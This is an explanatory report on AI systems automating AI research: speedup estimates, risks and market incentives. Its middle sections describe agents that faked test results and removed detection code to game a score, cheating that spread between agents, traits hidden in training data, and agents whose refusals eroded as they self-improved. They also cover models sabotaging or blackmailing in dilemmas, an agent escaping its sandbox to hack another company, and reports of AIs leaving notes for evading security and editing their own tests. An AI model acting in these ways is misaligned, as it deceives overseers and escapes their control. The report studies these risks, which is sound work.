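Anthropic's code figures offer some evidence about which account is closer to the truth. In a mid-2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa starts from the eightfold increase in code and supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, so each piece of code would still need as much planning, discussion and analysis as before. Researchers could then at most double their code output, even if coding took no time, because the other work would fill the day. They produced eight times as much, so the mix of work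 must have changed.

Kwa instead uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics that lets people do more of whatever has become cheap:

researcher speedup = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The result hardly changes if coding is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes. If AI helps less with the most important code, which seems likely, the speedup falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's central estimate is a speedup of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

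Kwa's estimate depends on the weak assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI often writes longer programs for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' code was perhaps 1.83 times as long when they could use AI. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4-fold after adjusting for length, and Kwa's estimate would fall to about 2. Researchers also write programs that they would never have bothered with before, such as Kwa's example of a diagram showing how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. If most of the additional code is of this kind, the mix of useful work may have changed very little, and the Amdahl example may be roughly right.

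Kwa's 2.83 is a speedup for researchers, not for the lab as a whole. Under Greenblatt's formula, with no additional compute, it makes software progress 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of software progress would take a researcher speedup of about 3.5. Cotra's figure is much higher because it also accounts for growth in training compute and for easy ideas running out.

### When the gains compound

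If AI doubles a lab's research speed, the lab will keep getting faster only if each improvement brings the next one sooner. That may not happen even if AI does all the research.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that the lab gets from those chips. When efficiency doubles, the lab can do twice as much research per day. But the next doubling also takes more research, because the lab has already found the easier improvements. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Since the lab now works twice as fast:

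time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down. The last column of the table shows how long it takes to make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, if the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
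|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 25 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 18 years |

A modest difference in r changes the result from two years to eighteen. At r = 1.2, the formula also gives infinitely many doublings in just over three years. That can't happen, for the same reason that Solomonoff's speed explosion can't go on forever. Eventually software approaches the best that the chips allow, and r falls.

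Past progress leaves r uncertain. The same threefold yearly gain from algorithms is about 1.6 doublings of efficiency. That makes r about 1.2 if cumulative research effort grew 2.5-fold a year over the same period, but about 0.7 if it grew fivefold. Measuring that growth requires combining people of very different ability and experiments of very different size, and reasonable methods could give either growth rate.

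### What METR's findings change

Tom Davidson, who has published mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, used METR's findings to reassess the loop one stage at a time. He asked how much more research labour a lab gets from better AI, how much that labour adds to total research effort when compute is limited, and how much progress that effort produces.

Davidson now thinks the first effect is much stronger than it had seemed, because a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models greatly increased the work they could do. He thinks the second is somewhat stronger. Some economists had argued that more labour would make little difference without more compute, but according to METR, Anthropic has already doubled its pace mainly through labour. He thinks the third is slightly stronger, because some recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected.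 People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should revise their estimate of this third effect the most, since something must have made progress easier.

The first two effects can pull in opposite directions, as a small change to the formula shows. Let s be the number of times research effort doubles when software efficiency doubles once. The ratio of each doubling time to the last becomes 2^(1/r − s), and the simple model above assumes that s is 1. If chips are fixed and labour counts for 0.55 of research effort, as in Greenblatt's formula, s falls to 0.55. Each doubling then takes 1.22 times as long as the last, even with r at 1.2. But better software can make AI better at research as well as cheaper to run. If each doubling of efficiency quadruples the useful labour, s rises to 1.1, and each doubling takes only 0.83 times as long as the last.

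Davidson does not give a value for r and thinks the loop "still could go either way" once AI does all the research. Davidson is more confident that full automation is closer than it had seemed, and expects it to make AI progress two to three times faster even without compounding. Davidson doubts that society could cope with that pace.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect much more. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. One of their simplest methods, which extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty about its inputs. Those dates assume no further acceleration, so their forecast does not depend entirely on compounding. Extrapolating from staff reports of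 how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. But the straight-line forecast assumes that the recent pace will last, and if nostalgebraist's explanation for that pace is right, automation might not bring further gains.

### Compute, review and scarce ideas

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Acceleration is therefore unlikely to stop immediately, but a limit too weak to notice when research runs at twice the old pace could become severe at ten times the old pace.

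Compute is the most likely limit. Faster researchers can run better experiments on the same chips for a while, by stopping failures earlier and testing more on small models, but eventually they have to wait for compute. Davidson adds that some algorithms may work, or become discoverable, only when labs train larger models, which takes more compute. But labs keep adding chips. Kwa puts compute growth at about threefold a year, which by itself makes research effort grow about 1.6 times a year. A lab could therefore keep accelerating for some years even if the loop would slow down on fixed hardware, but its progress would then depend on how fast it could buy chips.

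Human review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026. Companies can relieve this bottleneck by checking less or by having AI check more. If the AI reviewers are good, the lab really does get faster. If they miss errors, the lab appears faster until a bad result spoils a large training run, and finding the mistake uses up some of the time saved. Benchmark scores and counts of merged code reflect the speedup immediately but reflect the lost time only later, if at all.

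The supply of good ideas may be the hardest limit to measure. In 153 runs, Prime Intellect's agents found many useful improvements but no fundamentally new method. Adding agents helps less if they all propose similar things, so a lab could run ten times as many agents and get only two or three times as many distinct ideas.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, calls a loop that works but loses part of its gains to friction in each round "lossy self-improvement". In the formula, such losses lower r or s. With s at 1, a fall in r from 1.2 to 0.9 is enough to turn a loop that speeds up into one that slows down. Lambert's view is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace, since a one-time gain can be large even when later rounds add less and less.

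### What AI researchers expected in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, just before Anthropic's progress sped up. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The team invited 182 people and sought out researchers who had worked on self-improvement, so the group does not represent the whole field.

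Seventeen participants expected AI to follow roughly the same path, first becoming very good at coding, then handling parts of a research project, then running whole projects. Most current lab researchers saw a fairly clear route through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Only two participants clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

The two sides gave several explanations for their disagreement. People at the labs said they had repeatedly seen confident predictions of a limit to AI progress fail. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that they remember decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. Sceptics added that labs need to impress investors, and that the researchers who join them already believe in rapid progress. All of these explanations could be true, but none of them establishes whether the gains compound.

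Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of both. One doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick the important ones in advance.

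Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that automation would amplify every other risk. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

Participants also disagreed about whether outsiders would get to use the most capable systems. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to use models that could do AI research only internally, and a fifth expected a public release. The main argument for withholding the models was that a release would help competitors. Another was that chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Those who expected a release argued that labs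 need revenue to keep raising money.

Field and colleagues asked participants what evidence would change their minds. Eight named coding ability, and several mentioned the length of tasks AI can finish alone. One suggested watching for a tenfold uplift to AI researchers. About fourteen months later, Cotra estimated an uplift of roughly that size at Anthropic. At the time, METR still found that AI could not, on its own, make major contributions to the most important parts of training.

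## What can go wrong when AI builds its successor

When a faulty model helps build the next one, its fault can end up in the successor's code, training data or safety tests, where it is harder to trace. Small experiments have demonstrated some of these failures, while others are so far supported only by arguments.

### Cheating on the measure

An automated research loop keeps a change that raises the score even if the change doesn't accomplish the task the score is meant to measure, and later versions build on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrote its own harness, showed how this can happen.

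Zhang and colleagues found that agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes stopped using their tools when the record of earlier steps grew very long, and wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead. In one case, the model reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, when no test had run. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, such logs then became part of the agent's context, so it later treated its code as having passed. Sakana AI calls this reward hacking, but it looks more like a malfunction, since the false logs mainly misled the agent itself.

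When the team asked the system to stop its agents from imitating tool calls, one agent cheated. The team's software added special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn one point for avoiding such imitations and a second for using real tools every time. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent made honest progress and scored 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, which its instructions had told it to leave alone. This stopped the software from detecting imitated tool calls but didn't fix the underlying problem.

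Because the cheat scored higher than the honest improvement, the system, left alone, would probably have produced more descendants of the cheat.

The developers caught it because the archive records every change. They had also hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when the code was visible. But this was a small experiment, and they were looking for this problem. Sakana AI was less careful with another system, which wrote faster programs for AI chips. Import AI (2025) reports that some of its results were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. A Twitter user examined the programs after Sakana had announced them. Recursive's checks for reward hacking, described earlier, address the same weakness.

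### How cheating spreads between agents

Labs increasingly run many agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether a cheat can spread this way. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly.

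Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw that a cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Comparing with the 7% rate overstates the effect of a teammate's example. When lone agents read an extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated without seeing any example. Seeing one accepted cheat raised that rate to 96% for the model Vaid used most, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

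Rejecting a cheat did not always keep other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. This may be because a rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

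The log of an automated research loop resembles this shared record, so one undetected cheat could encourage more. But the habit faded quickly. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. For the damage to last, the cheat would have to stay in the archive or enter the next model's training data, and Vaid didn't retrain any models.

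Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and a planted first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so copying cheats isn't inevitable. But Anthropic's training doesn't reliably prevent it. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Traits hidden in training data

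Companies often train a new model on text that an older one wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this text can pass on a trait of the older model even when the text has nothing to do with that trait. They called this effect subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment on openly available models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

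In one experiment, researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love pandas and then had it continue lists of random numbers. Software discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list. The researchers then trained a "student" on 10,000 of these lists. The student started as a copy of the same model but never saw the instruction. After training, it named pandas as its favourite animal more often than a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

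Some effects were very large. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a student gave Trump's name in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the ordinary student. Yet a statistical classifier scored only 0.53 at distinguishing the panda lists from ordinary ones, where guessing would score 0.5, so a content filter would have almost nothing to detect.

A model can also pass a trait to another model through ordinary English. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences faithfully, and a student model trained on the paraphrases showed a 19 percentage point increase in its preference for dolphins. The increase was 18 points even when the sentences contradicted that preference.

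The usual explanation is that the student starts with almost the same weights as the teacher. Training it to match the teacher on one subject moves its weights towards the teacher's and so also changes its behaviour on other subjects. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student could therefore inherit misalignment, a tendency to act against its developers' intentions, from harmless data. Researchers have transmitted misalignment this way, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes the result as modest and diffuse, with no specific goal passing to the student.

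Van der Weijden and colleagues found that the effect was strong in the Chinese model Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the French model Ministral. It may also depend on how companies train. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that uses less computing power because it leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on whether the student model had the same standing instructions as in training. One student named wolves in 50% of answers with those instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

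*Subliminal Steering* cites a reply by Feng, who found the effect at every size of LoRA correction after adjusting the training settings. This result weakens part of the objection but doesn't show that the effect persists when a company trains all the weights.

For a frontier lab, the danger probably depends on how closely related the two models are. A successor pretrained from scratch starts with different weights, which should make this kind of inheritance much weaker. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different models if the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. A company that repeatedly trains one model on that model's own output faces a greater risk.

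### Agents that become less safe as they learn

An agent can also become less safe when it improves itself without a teacher. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improved themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow, and called the harmful side effects "misevolution". The table shows how two coding agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after improving themselves on ordinary programming tasks.

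| What the agent changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Complied successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Complied successfully | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The first agent had only saved strategies from three rounds of fixing software bugs. The fix was to tell it to treat those memories as references rather than rules. The second had learned to write three answers and select the best. When someone asked for malicious code, it tended to select the most complete answer, which could also be the most dangerous.

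Models that changed their own weights also became less safe, even when their self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A company could add safety training after each round of self-improvement, but when Shao and colleagues tried this on one model, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-improvement. A frontier lab would put far more effort into safety training, so the result tells us more about the weakness of quick fixes than about the limits of such training.

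Later studies mostly support the finding. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. Saving examples of refusals helped, but the agents then refused too many reasonable requests. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) showed that an agent that completes a task unsafely can save its method as a reusable skill. The paper also describes a safeguard that blocked the spread of such skills while leaving the agent nearly as useful, so the trade-off between safety and usefulness isn't always severe.

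In *SEABench* (2026), self-improving agents completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for agents that stayed the same. They also had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 for the others. Both figures were about a third higher for the self-improving agents. They may have had more failures because an agent that gets further with a task has more chances to do something unsafe. If so, some of the extra failures, though just as real, come from greater ability rather than worse judgment.

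### A model that biases its own research

The failures above can happen without bad intentions. A more worrying possibility is that a model acquires goals its developers don't want and then works on its successor, which would give it a reason to pass those goals on. It might favour some experiments over others, report results selectively, or put less effort into safety research than into making models more capable. To succeed, it would have to pursue the same goal across many separate sessions, and its influence would have to survive checks by people and other models.

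*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved an average of 22% of the time in fictional dilemmas where it could sabotage research, blackmail someone or frame someone for a crime. The researchers think the model treated these prompts as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction, so the rate may be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary research work.

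Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning could distort research without any secret plan, because a model trying to make an experiment succeed may wrongly conclude that it did.

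The most striking but least certain report comes from Schlak, who relays a Reuters story, based on several unnamed sources, that an OpenAI system had left notes describing how future versions could get around internal security measures. If accurate, this is the closest known case to a model helping its successors escape control, though it falls short of a model corrupting the research that produces them.

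The main counterargument is that today's models usually behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. There is good reason to check a model's research for bias, though so far little reason to assume it is already corrupt.

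### Tests of a version that no longer exists

A safety test result applies to the version of the system that was tested. It stays relevant for a model with frozen weights, but a system that keeps changing its memory, tools or weights can change enough within hours that the result no longer applies.

Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated rounds, testing it every ten. It seemed safe until round 50, but by round 60 its safety had collapsed. Between those tests, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A safety certificate issued at round 50 would have been accurate at the time but almost useless ten rounds later. By contrast, the safety of the models that retrained their own weights declined gradually, so regular tests would have revealed a trend.

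The agent's collapse may have been less sudden than it looked, because each test used only ten questions. An agent that mishandles one question in ten on average has a 35% chance of making no mistakes on such a test.

A self-improvement loop that chooses programs by their old test scores can also keep building on a flawed one. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a case in which new tests exposed a flaw and the archive already contained a correct repair, but the flawed program still had the better historical score.

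Sometimes the AI that judges a system's safety changes along with the system, a problem that *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists among the field's open problems. A better safety score could then mean that the system has become safer or that the judge has become more lenient. A fixed set of old questions would help show which has happened, but it wouldn't cover dangers that appear only in newer systems.

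Testing methods can also become outdated. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The same method may therefore catch less misbehaviour in each new model, even if a company could afford to test every version.

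### Faster than review, and in few hands

According to Schlak, Anthropic's developers still have to check AI-written code line by line because it too often contains something that doesn't work. Their reviews had already become a bottleneck. Serious problems can also go unnoticed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped a protected test environment, broken into another AI company's system and stolen data. Nobody discovered this for several days. In three days, a loop running at Autoresearch's pace of 12 experiments an hour would complete 864.

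A company loses little by discarding three days of small experiments, and it can always run the loop more slowly. But competition discourages both, and discarding the experiments wouldn't undo harm outside the company, such as the theft of data.

Governments and courts move more slowly than a company's reviewers. Anthropic wrote that systems capable of recursive self-improvement "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". One reply is that society adopts technology slowly, so a sudden advance in a lab wouldn't immediately transform hospitals or schools. That delay gives people time to adapt to AI's effects on ordinary work, but it offers less protection against harm from the developer or the few people with early access.

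Early access could also concentrate power. Suppose two labs are six months apart and the leader doubles its pace. A year later, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and its rival one, so the gap has grown from six months to eighteen. If the leader also keeps its best model for internal use, outsiders may not know how far ahead it is. It would also need fewer researchers, so fewer people could refuse to take part or warn the public.

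This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has shown that what it predicts is happening. Several labs already use AI to speed up their research, and if they all accelerate at a similar rate, none will pull ahead. Ideas also move between companies when staff change jobs, as the founders of Mirendil and Discovery Loop show. Competition might still leave power with the few companies that have enough compute to use those ideas.

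### Whether automation helps safety research keep up

AI that speeds up research could also produce better safeguards. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that automating safety research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety work has to keep pace.

The strongest evidence comes from the experiment behind that article. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes. They aimed to raise the model's safety scores without making it less capable. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced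 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, to longer simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents therefore probably hadn't just learned to game the original tests. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

However, all ten problems already had benchmarks, which is partly why the team chose them. The team cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers are most dangerous on tasks that people can't judge well, because mistakes then pass unnoticed. The result is therefore reassuring about known, measurable failures, but much less so about subtle biases that nobody has learned to measure.

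Much depends on whether safety training carries over to situations it didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to the test, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included good ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples.

The team then trained the model on conversations in which it gave thoughtful advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas. This matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, documents about Claude's intended values, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

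Claude wrote the advice conversations, and the most important step was its final revision of each answer, without which the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. So a model can also help make its successors better behaved. The team used Claude Sonnet 4 because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove. A lab that always has its most capable model train the next one would give up that precaution.

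These experiments used older models and fictional tests. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on similar dilemmas, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Alignment training can therefore carry over broadly, but developers can't assume that it will, and a model may score well on a familiar test even when it hasn't.

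Even with reliable methods, safety research would have to keep up with the rest of AI research. Suppose AI doubles the speed of all capabilities research but only half of safety research, the half with clear measures of success. Safety research would then go 1.33 times as fast overall, and a lab would have to put 50% more effort into it to preserve the old balance between safety and capabilities.

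## Whether investors and customers restrain the risk

Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, expects the market to help keep self-improving AI safe, because a company that spends billions on an AI and finds it misaligned will turn it off. Customers and investors do punish visible faults that cost them money. But many of the failures described in the previous section would be hard to see or mostly harm other people.

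### Socher's case

Lichtenberg reports that Socher, speaking at a Fortune conference on 7 December 2026, described self-improvement as "on a spectrum", with no single moment when everything goes out of control. Socher argued that the AI still needs compute, and that even a robot factory that built more robots would need supplies. He also argued that people stay in charge because they define the rewards and the environments in which the AI improves, and that if an AI turns out badly anyway, its owner has a financial reason to shut it down. He said he is optimistic "because of capitalism", though he admitted that this "sounds kind of silly".

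He also opposes a pause. He argues that slowing everyone equally would keep the leading labs ahead, that other countries wouldn't slow down until they were in the lead, and that enforcing a real ban would require totalitarian surveillance.

In an interview with Thought Economics, Socher argued that having several superintelligences would push the risk of catastrophe towards zero. His argument assumes that people who want to prevent an engineered plague have far more resources than people who want to cause one. He also assumes that any system has a fixed number of weak points and that AI will make attacking each of them almost free. A defender could then try every attack on its own system first and fix whatever it found. Socher accepts some dangers, and told the Fortune audience that an AI trained to hack would keep getting better at it, which he called "a major issue".

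### Gradual progress and human-set rewards

Recent evidence supports Socher's view that self-improvement is gradual. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) describes a test that gave two agents six days each to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. The original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help but kept pursuing unpromising ideas, even after automated reviewers pointed out the problems. The study was small, and members of its core team had already publicly doubted that self-improvement was imminent.

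Gradual progress can still be fast. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace. The need for supplies also limits robots much more than software. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) identifies Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as the company that OpenAI's escaped agents hacked. Those agents needed only computers that OpenAI was already running, not a factory.

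Socher's argument about defence has a similar gap, because finding a weakness is easier than fixing it. A hospital may take months to replace vulnerable software, and a vaccine has to reach people before it protects them. The defender also needs to be able to trust its own AI, and whether it can is in doubt.

Socher's own example shows how hard rewards are to define. If a company tells an AI to raise its customer satisfaction score, he said, the quickest way is to create a million bots that call the hotline and give top ratings. If the company specifies that the ratings must come from real customers, the AI hands out a $1,000 gift certificate for each call. The company would soon notice either trick in its phone records or accounts, but it might never notice a subtler one.

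Socher also told Thought Economics that Recursive's AI would improve itself with "much, much less human intervention" than at any other lab. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are heading the same way, and that people will eventually be left reading reports of experiments that AIs have run. Piper adds that some AIs have already taken control of the computers they run on to edit the tests meant to assess them. Defining the reward gives people little control if the AI can change how that reward is measured.

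### Who would switch the AI off

A company will switch off a faulty AI only if it notices the fault and expects to lose more by leaving the AI on. Socher saw this incentive work at You.com, his previous company, where business customers cared a great deal about accurate search results because an employee who passed on a wrong answer could lose their job. He conceded that in the consumer market, rivals that put marketing ahead of accuracy may have chosen better. This suggests that the market rewards reliability mainly when buyers can measure it and are harmed when it is missing.

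Customers also can't reject a system that never reaches them. Recursive's automated research system mainly serves Recursive, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. One agent imitated an administrator's account name by replacing a Latin "e" with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before disclosing it, so customers had no chance to object during that time.

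When an AI harms someone other than its owner or its customers, the owner doesn't pay for the harm unless a court or regulator requires it. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. An incident may even create business for AI companies. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic stood to profit from selling cyber-defence tools, according to Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*.

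David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, believes that product liability already restrains the labs. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. This should make companies more careful about what they sell. It is poorly suited to systems they are still testing in-house, although other laws may apply there.

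Liability also deters small companies less. Suppose a company could fix a flaw by delaying a model, at a cost of $200 million, and the flaw has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. A company worth $900 billion would also choose to delay if it expected courts to make it pay in full. But a company worth $4.65 billion, as Recursive was in May, can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $46.5 million, less than the cost of the delay. This matters only if a start-up's AI can do that much damage, which today's probably can't.

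Even a company that notices a fault may not switch the AI off. In Socher's example, the response to the fake calls was a stricter instruction. Most companies would do the same because a patch preserves their investment. That is sensible if the patch removes the fault instead of hiding it. Recursive also can't switch off the copies of Flint that people have downloaded.

Customers sometimes press for more speed. According to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, some start-ups that rely on the two companies' models were alarmed when the companies pledged to slow down in 2026. Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026) takes the opposite position to Socher's and treats profit-seeking itself as the problem. That goes too far, because You.com's business customers did reward accuracy.

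### Whether a pause only helps the leaders

Socher is right that an equal slowdown favours whoever is ahead. If a rival is six months behind and both companies slow to half speed, the rival needs a year to reach the leader's present level. The list of supporters also fits his suspicion. Goertzel (2026) notes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed it, and Demis Hassabis backed it more cautiously.

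But a slowdown's effect on competition depends on how it works. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei rejects a full pause and wants to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The leading company would reach such a threshold first and have to wait while its rival caught up. It might still gain if it could afford a bigger safety team and meet the requirements sooner.

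Socher has an interest here too, since a young company that is far behind would lose the most from rules that preserve the current ranking. His argument against a ban also conflicts with his argument about compute. If self-improvement needs as much compute as he says, a government could monitor large data centres instead of everyone.

### How funding shapes behaviour

No published evidence shows that investor pressure made Recursive, Mirendil or Discovery Loop skip a safety check. The argument for concern is based on their incentives, some of which are weaker than they first appear.

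A start-up has to produce impressive results before its money runs out. Suppose it has enough cash for two years and needs six months to raise more. That leaves 18 months to impress investors, and a three-month safety review would use up a sixth of that time. Discovery Loop has far more room for such a delay than most start-ups, though it could spend its money quickly on compute. Frontier labs have even more room. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before it sold shares to the public.

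A start-up with no revenue has no customers to lose after an accident, but it also has none demanding a new model by a certain date. Frontier labs have sales to protect and customers who want new models. They also have rivals close behind. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes "closing the loop" the core of its business plan and warns that it will otherwise lose to competitors.

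Companies also tend to work on whatever impresses the next investor. In the post announcing Discovery Loop's funding, Dean wrote about the number of loops, the quality of the staff and their productivity, but not about safety. In October, FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, found no publicly identified safety, alignment or policy staff at Discovery Loop, and it gave a 25% chance that the company would name a safety or policy official by August 2027. Some of the company's engineers may work on safety under general job titles. GV, which backs Recursive, praised the founders' "commitment to safety" but mentioned no safety condition on the money in its announcement.

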